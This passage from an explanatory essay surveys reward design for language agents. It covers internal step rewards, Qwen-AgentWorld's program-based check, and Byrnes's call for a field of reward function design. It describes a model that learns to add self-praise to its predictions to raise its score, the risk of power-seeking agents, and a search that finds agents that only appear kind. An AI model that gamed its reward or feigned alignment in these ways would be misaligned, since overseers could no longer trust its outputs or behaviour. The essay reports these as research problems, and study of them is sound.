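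Agents that take many actions before learning whether they succeeded can also benefit from an internal reward. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the agent writes itself short guidance before each action, and training turns this guidance into a reward for that step. Agents trained this way did 8% better on three benchmarks than agents trained only on the environment's reward.

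*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows why an outside check is useful even when a separate model does the judging. Its language model learns to predict what a computer environment would display. Such a model can learn to add praise for itself to a prediction, which raises its score without improving the prediction. The remedy is to base part of the reward on a simple program that checks whether the output is correct, because praise does not affect the program's result.

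These systems confirm that a trainable reward can easily rise without any real improvement in what the agent achieves. But they count against the claim that the agent then necessarily loses its standard for telling good learning from bad. A checkable answer, a frozen judge or a reward from the environment can still provide that standard while other parts of the reward change. The self-judging model improved without such a check, but it had started from human examples and improved for only a few rounds.

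### Designing the reward function instead

Researchers working on self-judging hope machines will need less human guidance about what is good. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls for people to put more effort into working out what is good themselves. He expects future general AI to come from reinforcement-learning agents, which he thinks most of the field neglected once language models became successful. He names LeCun and Sutton among the few who share this expectation.

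In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he asks which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. He takes human social instincts as evidence that such functions exist, and wants researchers to find the principle behind these instincts and apply it to machines. But not all people are kind, and people grow up among others who can reward and punish them. A machine with the same instincts might turn out differently if it had a very different upbringing or far more power.

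Byrnes's proposal leaves room for learning. When a commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* asked how the field related to methods that infer a reward function from people's behaviour, he replied that it should include them, along with curiosity and other ideas. Designers could also use an outer search like the one that discovered the value of playing with boxes. But they would need a fitness function that recognised kindness in a simulated agent's life, and a search good at finding high scores would also be good at finding agents that only appeared kind.
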